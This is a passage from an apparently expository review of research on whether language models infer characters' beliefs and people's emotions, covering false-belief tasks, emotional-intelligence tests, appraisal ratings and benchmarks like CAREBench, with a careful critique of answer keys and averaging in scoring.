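The experiments on activations cover a few models that do well on the chosen task. Trott and colleagues asked how common such success is. They gave 41 open models 192 short passages based on 12 scenarios. In one scenario, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David is away when she moves it in half of the passages and present in the others. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word after "David thinks the wine is in the".

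In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably with what David could know. If the location a model rated more probable counts as its answer, the models averaged 56% correct, barely above guessing, and the best scored 74.5%. The 613 people who each completed one passage got 83% right.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Once the researchers allowed for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a significant difference. But size predicted accuracy only loosely. The best model had 13 billion parameters, and seven larger models that the researchers tested separately, most of them with 70 billion or more, scored between 58% and 73%. The answers of all seven did change with what the character could know.

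The study also used the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour the statistics of language could explain. If people answered only from the predictability of the words, David's presence should not help to predict their answers once a model's probabilities are known. It still helped for every model. The best model's probabilities accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages. Much of the other 74% must be chance rather than reasoning about minds, because 613 people spread over 192 passages gives only about three answers per passage.

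Word statistics explain a subtler effect better. People and models chose the original location more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after a sentence about where he looks for it. People tend to say "David thinks" when they doubt that he is right, and a model could learn this association from text. This effect was about as large in people as in the typical model, while the effect of David's presence was larger in people than in any of the models.

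The tested models don't set an upper limit on what can be learned from text, since Trott and colleagues left out the strongest closed models. Companies don't disclose enough about how they train those models to make them good evidence about language statistics alone. People score 83% after hearing and reading far fewer words than any of the tested models trained on, so they probably draw on something else as well.

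### What remains of the pattern-matching claim

The claim that models only match surface patterns is hard to maintain for the models in these experiments if it means that they go straight from familiar words to a familiar answer, without representing what a character believes. Llama's answer "beer" came from a label for a position in the story, and Steele's belief switch made models report Anna's colour even though the switch itself didn't supply any colour.

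A weaker version of the claim still holds. Training on text could have produced this machinery, and it may not be specific to minds. Steele and colleagues say that a companion paper finds the same arrangement for fiction, the past and what might have happened. A model may therefore separate Anna's belief from reality much as it separates a novel from reality. That would be enough to follow a story that states who believes what, but not to understand why Anna believes it or when she would change her mind.

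The same model can also score quite differently depending on how much the text spells out. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B got 92% to 95% right on Prakash's stories, where the prompt explains how beliefs form and the story says who can observe whom. It got 73% on Trott's passages, where a reader has to notice that David has gone out. The scoring differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-4's failures with transparent containers followed a similar pattern, largely disappearing once the story said what Anna had recognised. I think the best explanation is that the models can keep beliefs and facts apart but often fail to work out what a character has seen. None of these studies examined a model's internals while it failed on an altered story, which would be the obvious way to test this explanation.

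Newer models may work differently. *Beyond Belief Nesting* applies similar interventions to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, but outside researchers can't do the same with closed models such as GPT-5.

All of these experiments also concern beliefs about colours, contents and places. The right answer is usually a word already in the story, so the model only has to retrieve it. But Ana may never mention her relief at losing her job. A model would have to infer it from what it knows about her or about people in general, and a mechanism for looking up who saw what wouldn't be enough.

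## Predicting how people in general would feel

The events in a story can establish what a character believes but not what the character feels, so designers of tests about feelings need another source for the correct answers.

### Where the answer keys come from

The designers of the MSCEIT, a well-known test of emotional intelligence, at first used the consensus of ordinary people to decide which answers were correct. Critics objected that this could miss people who understand emotions unusually well, since they might disagree with the majority. The designers then recommended using a panel of experts instead. Under the scoring described in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, a test-taker who chose the same answer as 81% of the experts received 0.81 of a mark. Other researchers used a theory of emotion to decide which answers were correct.

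Some designers also tried scoring answers against what the person in the situation reported feeling, as studies of empathic accuracy do. They gave this up, partly to avoid unusual reactions like Ana's relief at losing her job. The remaining methods all reward knowledge of typical reactions.

Questions about how to handle a feeling are even harder to mark. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* gives the example of someone who suppresses anger at a supervisor's criticism, which may be the best way to keep a good relationship with the supervisor but a poor way to keep one's self-esteem.

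### Scores on emotional-intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025.

Two of the tests ask what someone feels. In one item of the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key comes from a theory that people's emotions are shaped by their appraisals, meaning how they evaluate an event, for example as unfair, controllable or important to their goals. Alfonso should feel relief because something he disliked has ended. The other three tests ask what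 to do or think. In one item, a colleague who has just been dismissed starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting, and you choose among five ways to respond.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first human column comes from the original studies of each test, and the second from people whom Schlegel and colleagues recruited.

| Test | What it asks | Source of the key | Models | People, original studies | People, new samples |
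|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Which emotion a situation causes | Appraisal theory | 78 | 60 | 63 (short form) |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions a character felt | Theory and research on emotional cues | 85 | 67 | 68 |
| STEM | What would help a character most | Experts | 78 | 52 | 69 (short form) |
| GECo Regulation | How to think about your own setback | Research on helpful and harmful strategies | 86 | 56 | 54 |
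| GECo Management | How to respond to someone at work | Conflict-management theory | 75 | 45 | 54 |
| Average | | | 81 | 56 | 62 |

The models' lead over people is 25 percentage points with the original samples and 19 with the new ones, though the short forms make the second comparison less exact. The lead also depends on which people take the test. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, compared models with psychology students in Sydney, who had scored 71% on the STEU. GPT-4o scored 80%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet (73%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (71%) were about level with the students. Three of the smallest models scored between 15% and 24%, about what guessing would give.

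The full STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends are online, so models may have seen some of the items in training. The GECo Regulation items are copyrighted and therefore less likely to have been in the training text, yet the models beat the original human sample by 30 points on them. Having seen published answers is therefore probably not the main reason for the models' lead.

Items that people found hard were also somewhat harder for the models, with a correlation of 0.46 across 105 items. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text in similar ways. Debatable answer keys would produce the same pattern, since people and models would both lose marks on those items. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) offers some evidence of debatable keys, describing a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated the plausibility of a model's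 "wrong" STEU answers. They found some of those answers reasonable.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, with its own answer key. People averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, and the researchers reported that the two sets were equivalent in difficulty. But people scored much higher on ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM than on the original (93% against 69%), and much lower on its version of the GEMOK-Blends (47% against 68%). More than half of their answers on the new GEMOK-Blends differed from ChatGPT-4's key, which may mean that the questions are difficult or that the key is wrong.

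Newer models can score much lower on a different test. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on situations that experts had written in both Chinese and English. On questions with a fixed answer, the models averaged between 47% and 64% in Chinese and between 40% and 57% in English. They did worst at recognising emotions that a character was hiding, and no model exceeded 38% on those questions in English.

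In one such item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without explaining why, and the junior colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. The experts' answer is dissatisfaction and most models chose grievance, but a reader could defend either. GPT-5 also scored 58% on hidden emotions in Chinese and 32% in English, so the answer key may fit the Chinese versions better, or GPT-5 may read the cues better in Chinese. Human scores would help show whether the models are bad at identifying hidden emotions or the answers are disputable, but the main results include none.

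### When a model fills in an empathy questionnaire

Williams and Rosman also gave 11 models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people how often they react to others' feelings in certain ways. Out of a maximum of 64, undergraduates had averaged about 44, while GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12. Williams and Rosman conclude that the models have less affective empathy than people.

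The questionnaire can't show this. People who fill it in report feelings they remember having. The researchers prompted the models to answer as if they were evaluating their own emotional experiences, which assumes that they have such experiences. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* makes the same objection to another questionnaire, whose statements assume that the respondent has experiences and a stable self.

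Training could also produce a low or a high score, whether or not the model feels anything. A model that has learned to deny having feelings will score low, and one that has learned to play a warm companion will score high. Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-reports are a doubtful measure of affective empathy even in people.

Five of the models scored 0. Half of the questionnaire's 16 items describe unempathetic reactions, and the standard scoring reverses them, so a respondent who answered "never" to everything would score 32. To score 0, a model would have to answer "never" to every empathetic item and "always" to every unempathetic one. It seems more likely that those models declined to answer or that the researchers didn't reverse the items.

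A questionnaire can still show how a model describes itself under a particular prompt, and whether that description changes with the prompt or the model version. This may matter to users who believe the descriptions.

### Changing the goal and keeping the event

Rejection usually disappoints people, so a model could predict disappointment from the word "rejected" alone. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) uses questions that rule out this shortcut. In one story, Amy applies to a local state college and a private college, and one accepts her while the other rejects her. She may want either college, and she may think she can influence the decision or that it is mostly random. The two outcomes, two goals and two views about control give eight versions of the story. Each outcome is the one Amy wanted in half of its versions, so a model can't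 tell from the outcome alone whether she got good news.

Each question leaves out one element. The test-taker infers Amy's emotion from the outcome and her appraisals, or uses her emotion to infer the outcome or an appraisal, such as whether the outcome was what she wanted. A second set of stories varied whether the outcome was safe and whether the character expected it. The researchers produced 1,280 questions from 20 such situations, and half of the questions came with a picture of a facial expression. A total of 567 people answered the questions, giving about 20 answers per question.

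Gandhi and colleagues labelled each story with the emotion that appraisal theory predicts. In the stories about safety and expectation, this label matched the majority's answer only 41% of the time, whereas individual participants matched the majority 69% of the time. The researchers therefore used the majority's answer as the answer key. The mismatch is a reason for caution about other tests with answer keys based on theory. However, the researchers offered only four emotion words in each set, and other words might have fitted better.

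The table shows how often people and models agreed with the majority on the stories without pictures. The paper reports each of these results for a single model, either GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| What to infer | Guessing | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, in stories about goals and control | 25 | 64 | 62 (Claude) |
| Outcome, in stories about goals and control | 50 | 92 | 81 (GPT-4) |
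| Outcome, in stories about safety and expectation | 50 | 76 | 90 (GPT-4) |
| Whether the outcome was what the character wanted | 50 | 86 | 89 (GPT-4) |
| Whether the character felt in control | 50 | 73 | 87 (Claude) |
| Whether the character felt safe | 50 | 70 | 61 (Claude) |

These results are better evidence of reasoning about feelings than a high score on the STEU, because the event alone doesn't determine the answer. The models combined what happened with what the character wanted and believed. Asking them to reason step by step raised their agreement with the majority by about 7 percentage points on average.

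A model can score higher than people do without understanding Amy better than they do. When 70% of people choose one answer, individuals match the majority 70% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's answer scores 100%. That model is better than most people at naming the typical answer. Even a model with a perfect score would give a different emotion from about 36% of the individual answers in the first row.

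Amy is invented, so everyone in the majority here is also an observer. Tak and Gratch (2024) found that GPT-4's answers are closer to outsiders' judgements of this kind than to people's reports about themselves.

### Ratings of words and pictures

Psychologists have published large sets of words and pictures with the average emotional rating people gave each one. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues had five models rate the same items. They ran each model 20 times and averaged its ratings.

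GPT-4o's average ratings of words correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 with people's ratings for emotions such as happiness and fear. The correlation was 0.90 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) but 0.79 for arousal (how calming or exciting it is). The arousal correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.81 across all the models' ratings of words and pictures.

The models may have seen the published ratings in training. But *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using models for such ratings, reports that models' valence and arousal ratings of English words also correlated above 0.9 with newly collected human ratings.

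People also agree less about arousal than about valence. In *5956 German affective norms for atmospheres in organizations (GANAiO)*, the average ratings from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.92 for valence but only 0.68 for arousal. After the usual correction for splitting the sample, the full German sample's arousal averages had a reliability of 0.81. The best possible correlation with an average rating is the square root of its reliability, so even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.90. If the English ratings are similar, human disagreement explains part of GPT-4o's lower score on arousal but not all of it.

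Ogg and colleagues also found that a model's 20 ratings of the same item varied less than people's. The model's ratings vary because it chooses tokens randomly, whereas people's ratings of a word like "dog" vary because their memories and tastes differ. Twenty runs of GPT-4o therefore can't replace 20 people, even when the average ratings agree.

### Emotion concepts with sharper boundaries

*Too Categorical to be Human*, a study from Pennsylvania State University, examined how much instances of the same emotion differ. In the study, 72 people in the United States and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash (both released in 2026), rated everyday scenarios that named an emotion, in the form "Imagine that you recently... and you felt guilt". The 270 scenarios covered 15 emotions. Each was rated on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it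 took.

People's ratings for different emotions overlapped far more than the models' did. Someone with a broad concept of guilt, for example, might rate guilt about forgetting a birthday quite differently from guilt about leaving a sick parent, and might rate some guilty situations much like sad ones. The researchers used a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the 17 ratings alone. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it recognised each emotion, it scored 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models'. The two newest models were among those with the most sharply separated concepts, so greater general ability hasn't made models more like people in this respect.

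Each scenario had fewer than four human ratings on average, and disagreement among so few people could make the human concepts look less distinct. The researchers report that the difference remained when they controlled for this noise. It also remained when they removed the emotion word from the models' prompts, although the models then took the scenario to be about a different emotion 47% of the time. Asking a model to answer as someone of a particular nationality had almost no effect. Adding personality traits made the variability of the models' ratings closer to that of people's, but the traits that did this most also made the ratings less accurate on average.

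A model that exaggerates the difference between guilt and sadness can still rank situations correctly by how guilty people would feel, so sharp boundaries between emotions are compatible with the high correlations that Ogg and colleagues found. The exaggeration matters more when someone's guilt isn't typical, because the model may predict that they see their situation as guilty people usually do.

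### From the average to one person

Agreement with an average says surprisingly little about accuracy for the individuals in it. Suppose many people rate the same events. Each rating x is the sum of a part s that everyone shares and a part d that is particular to the person, and the two parts are uncorrelated. The shared fraction of the variance is

ρ = Var(s) ÷ (Var(s) + Var(d)).

A model that perfectly predicts the shared part has a correlation of √ρ with individual ratings. If half of the variance is shared, that is √0.5, or about 0.71. The same model would have a correlation of nearly 1 with the average rating of many people, because averaging cancels out the individual parts and leaves almost only the shared part.

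A model with a correlation of 0.95 with the average would reach about 0.95 × √ρ with individuals, assuming that it knows nothing else about them:

| Shared fraction of the variance | Best possible correlation with individuals | Correlation with individuals for a model at 0.95 with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 18% | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The last row comes from the appraisal ratings in *Too Categorical to be Human*. Averages of about 3.7 people's ratings had a reliability of 0.441. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to the reliability of a single person's rating, 0.441 ÷ (3.7 − 2.7 × 0.441), or about 0.18, so any two people often disagreed. Averaging over people and scenarios still makes the ratings look like a consensus. When the researchers split the participants into random halves, the two halves' average profiles of each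 emotion correlated at 0.91.

0.42 isn't a general limit on predicting feelings, because the shared fraction will differ for other questions. People probably agree more about whether a funeral is sad than about how much effort a situation took.

Some of the differences between people's ratings are also noise that nobody could predict, such as a careless click or a rating the same person would change tomorrow. But in the same study, the differences between people on one random half of their scenarios correlated at 0.66 with the differences on the other half, so some of them are stable. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't predict these stable differences.

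## Matching the feelings that the person concerned reported

Amy and her college applications are invented, as are the people in most of the tests described so far. In other tests, researchers ask people to describe something that happened to them and rate how they felt about it. A model can then give the answer most readers would give and still be wrong about how that person felt.

### Invented characters and real authors

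Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, tested GPT-4 on both kinds of material. Their first study used 200 stories that Skerry and Saxe had written for a brain study. Each story puts a character in a situation meant to cause one of 20 emotions, without mentioning the character's reaction. In one, a student studies hard but can't answer half of a quiz because her section leader forgot to assign the readings, and the section leader then refuses to raise her grade. People had already rated the stories on 38 appraisals and eight measures of emotion. GPT-4 rated each story on the same scales eight times.

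GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.95 for how pleasant the situation was, 0.97 for happiness and 0.94 for sadness. The correlation was lower for surprise (0.67), which GPT-4 attributed to the characters much more than people did. It was lowest for whether the emotion was about something that had already happened (0.53), which people also disagreed about.

GPT-4's ratings separated the 20 emotions more sharply than people's did, as newer models' ratings did in *Too Categorical to be Human*. A classifier using ten of the appraisals identified the intended emotion 94.5% of the time from GPT-4's ratings and 45.8% of the time from people's. This comparison favours GPT-4 because its eight ratings of a story came from a setting that makes its answers nearly identical, while the human ratings came from different people. If ratings of the same story appeared in both the training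 and the test data, the classifier could also have recognised the story rather than the emotion.

The second study used 1,200 real events from a collection by Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger. The person who wrote each description rated the event from 1 to 5 on 21 appraisals and chose one of 12 emotions or "no emotion". Five readers and GPT-4 then answered the same questions about how the writer had felt. Tak and Gratch measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives some of the 21 appraisals, and its last row gives the average of all 21.

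| Appraisal | Author and average reader | Author and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 | Readers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event was pleasant | 0.813 | 0.803 | 0.911 | 0.743 |
| The author was responsible | 0.684 | 0.655 | 0.784 | 0.583 |
| The event was sudden | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.766 | 0.491 |
| The situation took effort | 0.441 | 0.478 | 0.720 | 0.358 |
| The situation was urgent | 0.327 | 0.257 | 0.466 | 0.267 |
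| The author could predict the consequences | 0.295 | 0.158 | 0.352 | 0.227 |
| The author accepted the consequences | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.081 | 0.092 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 agreed more closely with the average reader than with the author on 20 of the 21 appraisals. The average reader matched the author better than GPT-4 did on 15 of them, though often by very little. The emotion labels showed a similar pattern. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 judges feelings as an average observer would.

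Readers and GPT-4 also had difficulty with the same appraisals. A short description usually makes clear whether an event was pleasant, but it seldom shows whether the author had come to terms with it.

### One reader or the average of five

The difference between 0.63 and 0.46 looks like strong evidence that GPT-4 takes an observer's point of view. But the 0.63 is agreement with the average of five readers, while the 0.46 is agreement with one author. For two sets of ratings with the same mean, alpha is approximately

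α = 2 Cov(x, y) ÷ (Var(x) + Var(y)).

Averaging five readers' ratings cancels out much of their individual variation. This lowers Var(y) but leaves the covariance with GPT-4's ratings the same as for a typical single reader, so alpha rises even though GPT-4's answers haven't changed. If GPT-4's ratings vary about as much as one reader's, the figures for the 21 appraisals imply that its average agreement with a single reader would be about 0.50, not much higher than its 0.46 with the author.

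So most of the apparent preference for the observer's view probably comes from averaging, though a real difference may remain for a few appraisals. For example, by the same calculation, GPT-4 would agree with a single reader at about 0.24 on whether the author could predict the consequences, compared with 0.16 with the author herself. She knows what else was happening in her life at the time, while GPT-4 and the readers have only her description.

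Averaging matters just as much when researchers ask whether a model beats people. Suppose Ana rates her control over losing her job at 2 on a five-point scale, and five observers guess 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their average guess is 3, which is off by one point. The typical observer does worse, with a root mean square error of about 1.7 points (the square root of the average squared error). In general,

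(typical observer's error)² = (error of the average guess)² + (spread of the guesses)²,

where the spread is the standard deviation. Here, that is 3 = 1 + 2. A model that guesses 3 beats the typical observer but only ties with the average of the five. It also needn't know anything about Ana, because 3 is just the middle of the scale.

Tak and Gratch set GPT-4 the harder test, since they compared it with the average reader, and it fell slightly short.

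### Reading a transcript and watching a video

Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, tested whether GPT-4, Claude and Gemini could infer feelings from transcripts of videos in which people talked about emotional events in their own lives. For comparison, 127 students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos, where they could also use the speakers' faces and voices. The models were at least as accurate as the students for both positive and negative emotions.

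The words of such a story therefore contain enough information for a model to match a student who can also see and hear the speaker. Faces and voices may still add information, which the students may have used badly. Oded and colleagues suggest that people may not make full use of the words either. Matching the students' average guess about each speaker would be harder than matching the typical student, for the same reason as with Ana's five observers.

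The preprint of *Reading Between the Lines* described the models as having "empathic accuracy". The published abstract uses that term only for people, whose accuracy it says is often linked to emotion and motivation, and describes the models as accurate in "emotional-appraisal". The new wording avoids implying that the models empathise.

### Longer stories and newer models

The event descriptions in Tak and Gratch's second study were only about 20 words long. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected longer accounts and tested newer models in *CAREBench*. They asked 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to recall a recent event that mattered to them emotionally. A chatbot asked what happened, what the person had wanted and how the event left them feeling, then combined the answers into a story that the person could correct.

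Each experiencer rated the event on 22 appraisals and how strongly positive and negative it had made them feel. They also chose any number of emotions from ten positive and ten negative groups, such as "hopeful, optimistic, encouraged". For 500 of the stories, the researchers then asked five observers to try to put themselves in the experiencer's place and answer the same questions. The models received the same instruction.

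They scored the choice of emotions with F1, which combines precision P, the share of the chosen emotions that the experiencer also chose, and recall R, the share of the experiencer's emotions that the observer or model found:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

If Ana chose "calm" and "hopeful" and a model chose "hopeful", "proud" and "grateful", its precision would be 1/3, its recall 1/2 and its F1 0.4. The researchers calculated F1 for each story, for all choices pooled, and for each emotion separately before averaging. The human column shows how individual observers scored.

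| Measure | Better score | Single observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on appraisals | Lower | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Error on strength of positive feeling | Lower | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| Error on strength of negative feeling | Lower | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Positive emotions, by story | Higher | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
| Positive emotions, pooled | Higher | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.517 |
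| Positive emotions, by emotion | Higher | 0.470 | 0.499 | 0.475 |
| Negative emotions, by story | Higher | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Negative emotions, pooled | Higher | 0.543 | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Negative emotions, by emotion | Higher | 0.449 | 0.513 | 0.500 |

Both models identified negative emotions better than single observers did, whichever way the researchers calculated the score. The models were clearly behind on positive emotions only when the researchers scored each story separately, so Sun and colleagues' conclusion that positive emotions remain difficult for models depends on the scoring method.

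One possible reason is that more than half of the experiencers chose no positive emotion. If a model scores 1 on such a story for also choosing none and 0 otherwise, adding even one mild positive emotion loses the whole mark. Claude chose some positive emotions too freely. It named sympathy more than twice as often as observers did, relative to how often experiencers reported it, and was usually wrong. But the models also missed some positive emotions more often than observers did. GPT-5.2 recognised hope in 32% of the people who reported it, while observers recognised it in 60%.

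The models' lead on appraisals is less impressive than it looks. If experiencers had used all five points of the scale equally often, a model that always answered "neither agree nor disagree" would have an error of 0.354, assuming that the score divides errors by the length of the scale, as is usual. That is slightly better than Claude's 0.357. The comparison is reasonable because Sun and colleagues report that most appraisals had fairly balanced ratings. Claude's answers could still contain useful information, since answers that used the full scale and correlated with the experiencers' at 0.5 would also have an error of 0.354. The measure doesn't distinguish such answers from constant neutral ones, and it penalises observers who give definite answers.

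PsyLLM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on counselling dialogues, had the lowest error on appraisals of the six models (0.349), but it did worse than Claude and GPT-5.2 at naming emotions on all six F1 measures. This is another reason not to take a low error on appraisals as a sign that a model understood the story.

The average of the five observers might also have beaten Claude. By the formula for Ana's observers, it would have if the standard deviation of the observers' ratings of the same story was more than about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. It probably was, because when Sun and colleagues ran four other models repeatedly, the spread of the models' ratings differed from the observers' by more than 0.8 on average. Repeated answers from one model usually vary little, so that difference would be hard to explain if the observers had nearly agreed.

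### When a model explains the feeling first

Sun and colleagues also asked the experiencers to explain their appraisals, with questions such as whether they had felt in control and who was most responsible for what had happened. Each model answered the same questions as if it were the experiencer. The researchers then added either the experiencer's explanations or the model's to the story and asked the model for the ratings again.

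| What the model read | Claude, error on appraisals | GPT-5.2, error on appraisals | Claude, negative emotions by story | GPT-5.2, negative emotions by story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story | 0.357 | 0.365 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| The story and the experiencer's explanations | 0.338 | 0.343 | 0.630 | 0.627 |
| The story and the model's own explanations | 0.374 | 0.376 | 0.584 | 0.527 |

The experiencers' explanations made the models' appraisals slightly more accurate but didn't help them name negative emotions by story. The models' own explanations made both worse, and GPT-5.2's score for negative emotions fell below that of single observers (0.564).

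Sun and colleagues noticed that the models' explanations often exaggerated the emotion. In one story, a basketball fan had bet on his team and watched it lose. When asked whether he had felt in control, he said no, because he was only watching from home. Claude also answered no, but wrote that losing the bet had left him feeling "completely powerless and frustrated". If a model treats its own exaggeration as part of the story, it will overestimate how bad the person felt. This would fit the increase in error on the strength of negative feelings, from 0.237 to 0.285 for Claude and from 0.251 to 0.298 for GPT-5.2.

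Claude's explanations were also sometimes closer than a human observer's to those of the person who had the experience. One narrator wrote that a friend's 96-year-old mother had died, that death was becoming common at the narrator's age, and that the event had left the narrator feeling "OK". When asked how it had helped or hurt, the narrator answered that it hadn't really done either. A human observer gave the typical reaction to a death, writing that it had hurt because someone the narrator knew had died. Claude followed the narrator's account and wrote that it hadn't really hurt.

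Across 100 stories, two evaluators judged 57% of Claude's and GPT-5.2's explanations of a person's feelings consistent with that person's own explanation, compared with 45% of human observers' explanations. When the evaluators had to pick which of seven explanations, six from models and one from an observer, was closest to the person's own, they chose the observer's 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%. They agreed on the closest one in only 22% of cases, so these results don't show whether the models or the observers explained people's feelings better.

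The models did respond to people's explanations. Sun and colleagues took cases where the experiencer and an observer had opposite views on an appraisal, and replaced the experiencer's explanation with the observer's. On most appraisals, the ratings of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 shifted in the direction of the observer's view. These models could therefore use someone's view of an event when the text stated it, but they had more difficulty supplying that view themselves.

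### Predicting where observers disagree

An observer could also help by recognising when a story leaves room for doubt. Sun and colleagues tested this with four open models: Qwen 3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, PsyLLM and EmoLLaMA. They ran each model repeatedly on the same story and checked whether its ratings varied most on the appraisals that the five observers disagreed about most.

The correlations were weak, ranging from −0.06 to 0.20, and Qwen identified the most disputed of the 22 appraisals 5.4% of the time, compared with 4.5% for random guessing. Telling the models about each observer's background and personality helped Qwen slightly but worsened the correlations for the other three. Giving them the observers' own explanations helped three of the four, but the highest correlation, Qwen's, rose only to 0.27.

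A model's runs vary because it chooses tokens randomly, so there is no strong reason to expect this variation to follow disagreements between people. Asking a model directly which appraisals people would dispute might work better. Sun and colleagues didn't run this test on GPT-5.2 or Claude, so the poor results apply to much smaller models than those that beat single observers.

### Guessing the word the author wrote

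In many CAREBench stories, people name their feelings because the chatbot asked how the event had left them feeling. One parent, after an airline cancelled their family's flight to Disneyland Paris just before take-off, wrote that they felt "very, very angry and heartbroken". A model can get part of the answer right by copying those words.

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues instead removed the emotion words from people's posts and asked 14 models to fill them in. Their test, EXPRESS, uses more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which the author named an emotion with a phrase such as "I feel" or "I am". In one post, the missing word is "afraid", because the author got a role in a film without any acting experience and fears that the director will find out.

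GPT-4o, the most accurate of the models that worked from a written prompt, chose the author's exact word 31% of the time. The researchers also compared words by whether people associate them with each of eight basic emotions and with positive and negative sentiment, so "furious" could count as a match for "angry". GPT-4o's word matched the author's on all ten associations 39% of the time.

RoBERTa, a 2019 model with only 125 million parameters, chose the exact word 32% of the time. Its developers trained it to fill in missing words, which it can do without following instructions. Because GPT-4o and RoBERTa share this score, it probably measures, in part, how well a model knows which words people use in such sentences. GPT-4o's word was often close in meaning to the writer's but not the same. For example, models wrote "grateful" for "thankful". They also overused "anxious", "overwhelmed" and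 "frustrated", where people more often wrote "scared", "sad" or "tired".

Giving GPT-4o four examples of similar posts raised its share of exact words to 36%, perhaps because they showed how Reddit users write. Asking the seven models tested to think step by step lowered their average score from 21% to 17%, but GPT-4o's score barely changed. On a sample of 1,000 posts, giving GPT-4o the full post, which was about 1,000 words longer on average, made no difference either. The extra text presumably included more about the author, but either it didn't contain the missing clue or GPT-4o didn't use it.

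Shu and colleagues didn't ask people to fill in the blanks, so their results don't show how hard the task is. But for 213 posts where GPT-4o's word clearly differed from the author's, they asked three experts on emotion to compare the two words without telling them which was which. At least two experts preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 posts, preferred the author's in 89, and considered both equally suitable in 5. In the other 22, all three gave different answers.

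The experts were also observers, and could judge only which word suited the post. Their choices show that a post often fits more than one emotion and that GPT-4o's mistakes were usually plausible, but not that GPT-4o knew better than the writers what they felt. If Ana wrote about losing her job without explaining how much she disliked it, experts might well make Ben's mistake and prefer "frightened" to "relieved".

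### What a person's own report can settle

The experiencer's report is the best standard available, but the way researchers obtain it affects what a model's score means.

In most of these studies, people reported their feelings about past events. Tak and Gratch note that people tend to remember intense or long-lasting emotions, and may not accurately report feelings from long ago or a series of mixed feelings. If Ana was frightened on the day she lost her job but felt relieved a month later, her description and her ratings might both reflect the relief. A model that predicted relief would then match how she remembers the event, but perhaps not how she felt at the time.

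People also chose which events to describe. An event that someone remembers as emotional probably caused a clearer reaction than an ordinary disagreement at work, so these tests may overstate how well models read everyday situations. Troiano's team tried to reduce this problem by encouraging people to describe less typical events. CAREBench offers less evidence about positive feelings than negative ones, because 771 of its 1,000 experiencers reported negative emotions and 456 reported positive ones.

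The choice of event can also put a model at a disadvantage. In an earlier study, Tak and Gratch asked people to recall emotional situations but didn't tell the model that the events had been important to those people. Someone who writes two flat sentences about a missed phone call may have chosen it because it was the last call from a parent. The writer knows this when giving the ratings, but the reader may not.

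CAREBench adds another complication because OpenAI's GPT-4o assembled the stories from people's answers. Sun and colleagues instructed it to keep the person's own words as far as possible, and people could correct the result, but they acknowledge that GPT-4o may have added details. It may also have removed hesitations and contradictions that would have helped a human reader notice mixed feelings. The observers and the models read the same text, so this needn't favour either, but it would be useful to check how both score on people's unedited answers compared with the assembled stories.

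Reddit users' own words are a weaker standard than ratings. Someone who writes "I'm scared I'll miss the bus" may not feel much fear, and didn't choose the word from a list of alternatives. But nobody asked these users to produce an emotional story for a study, and they often wrote while the situation was still going on.

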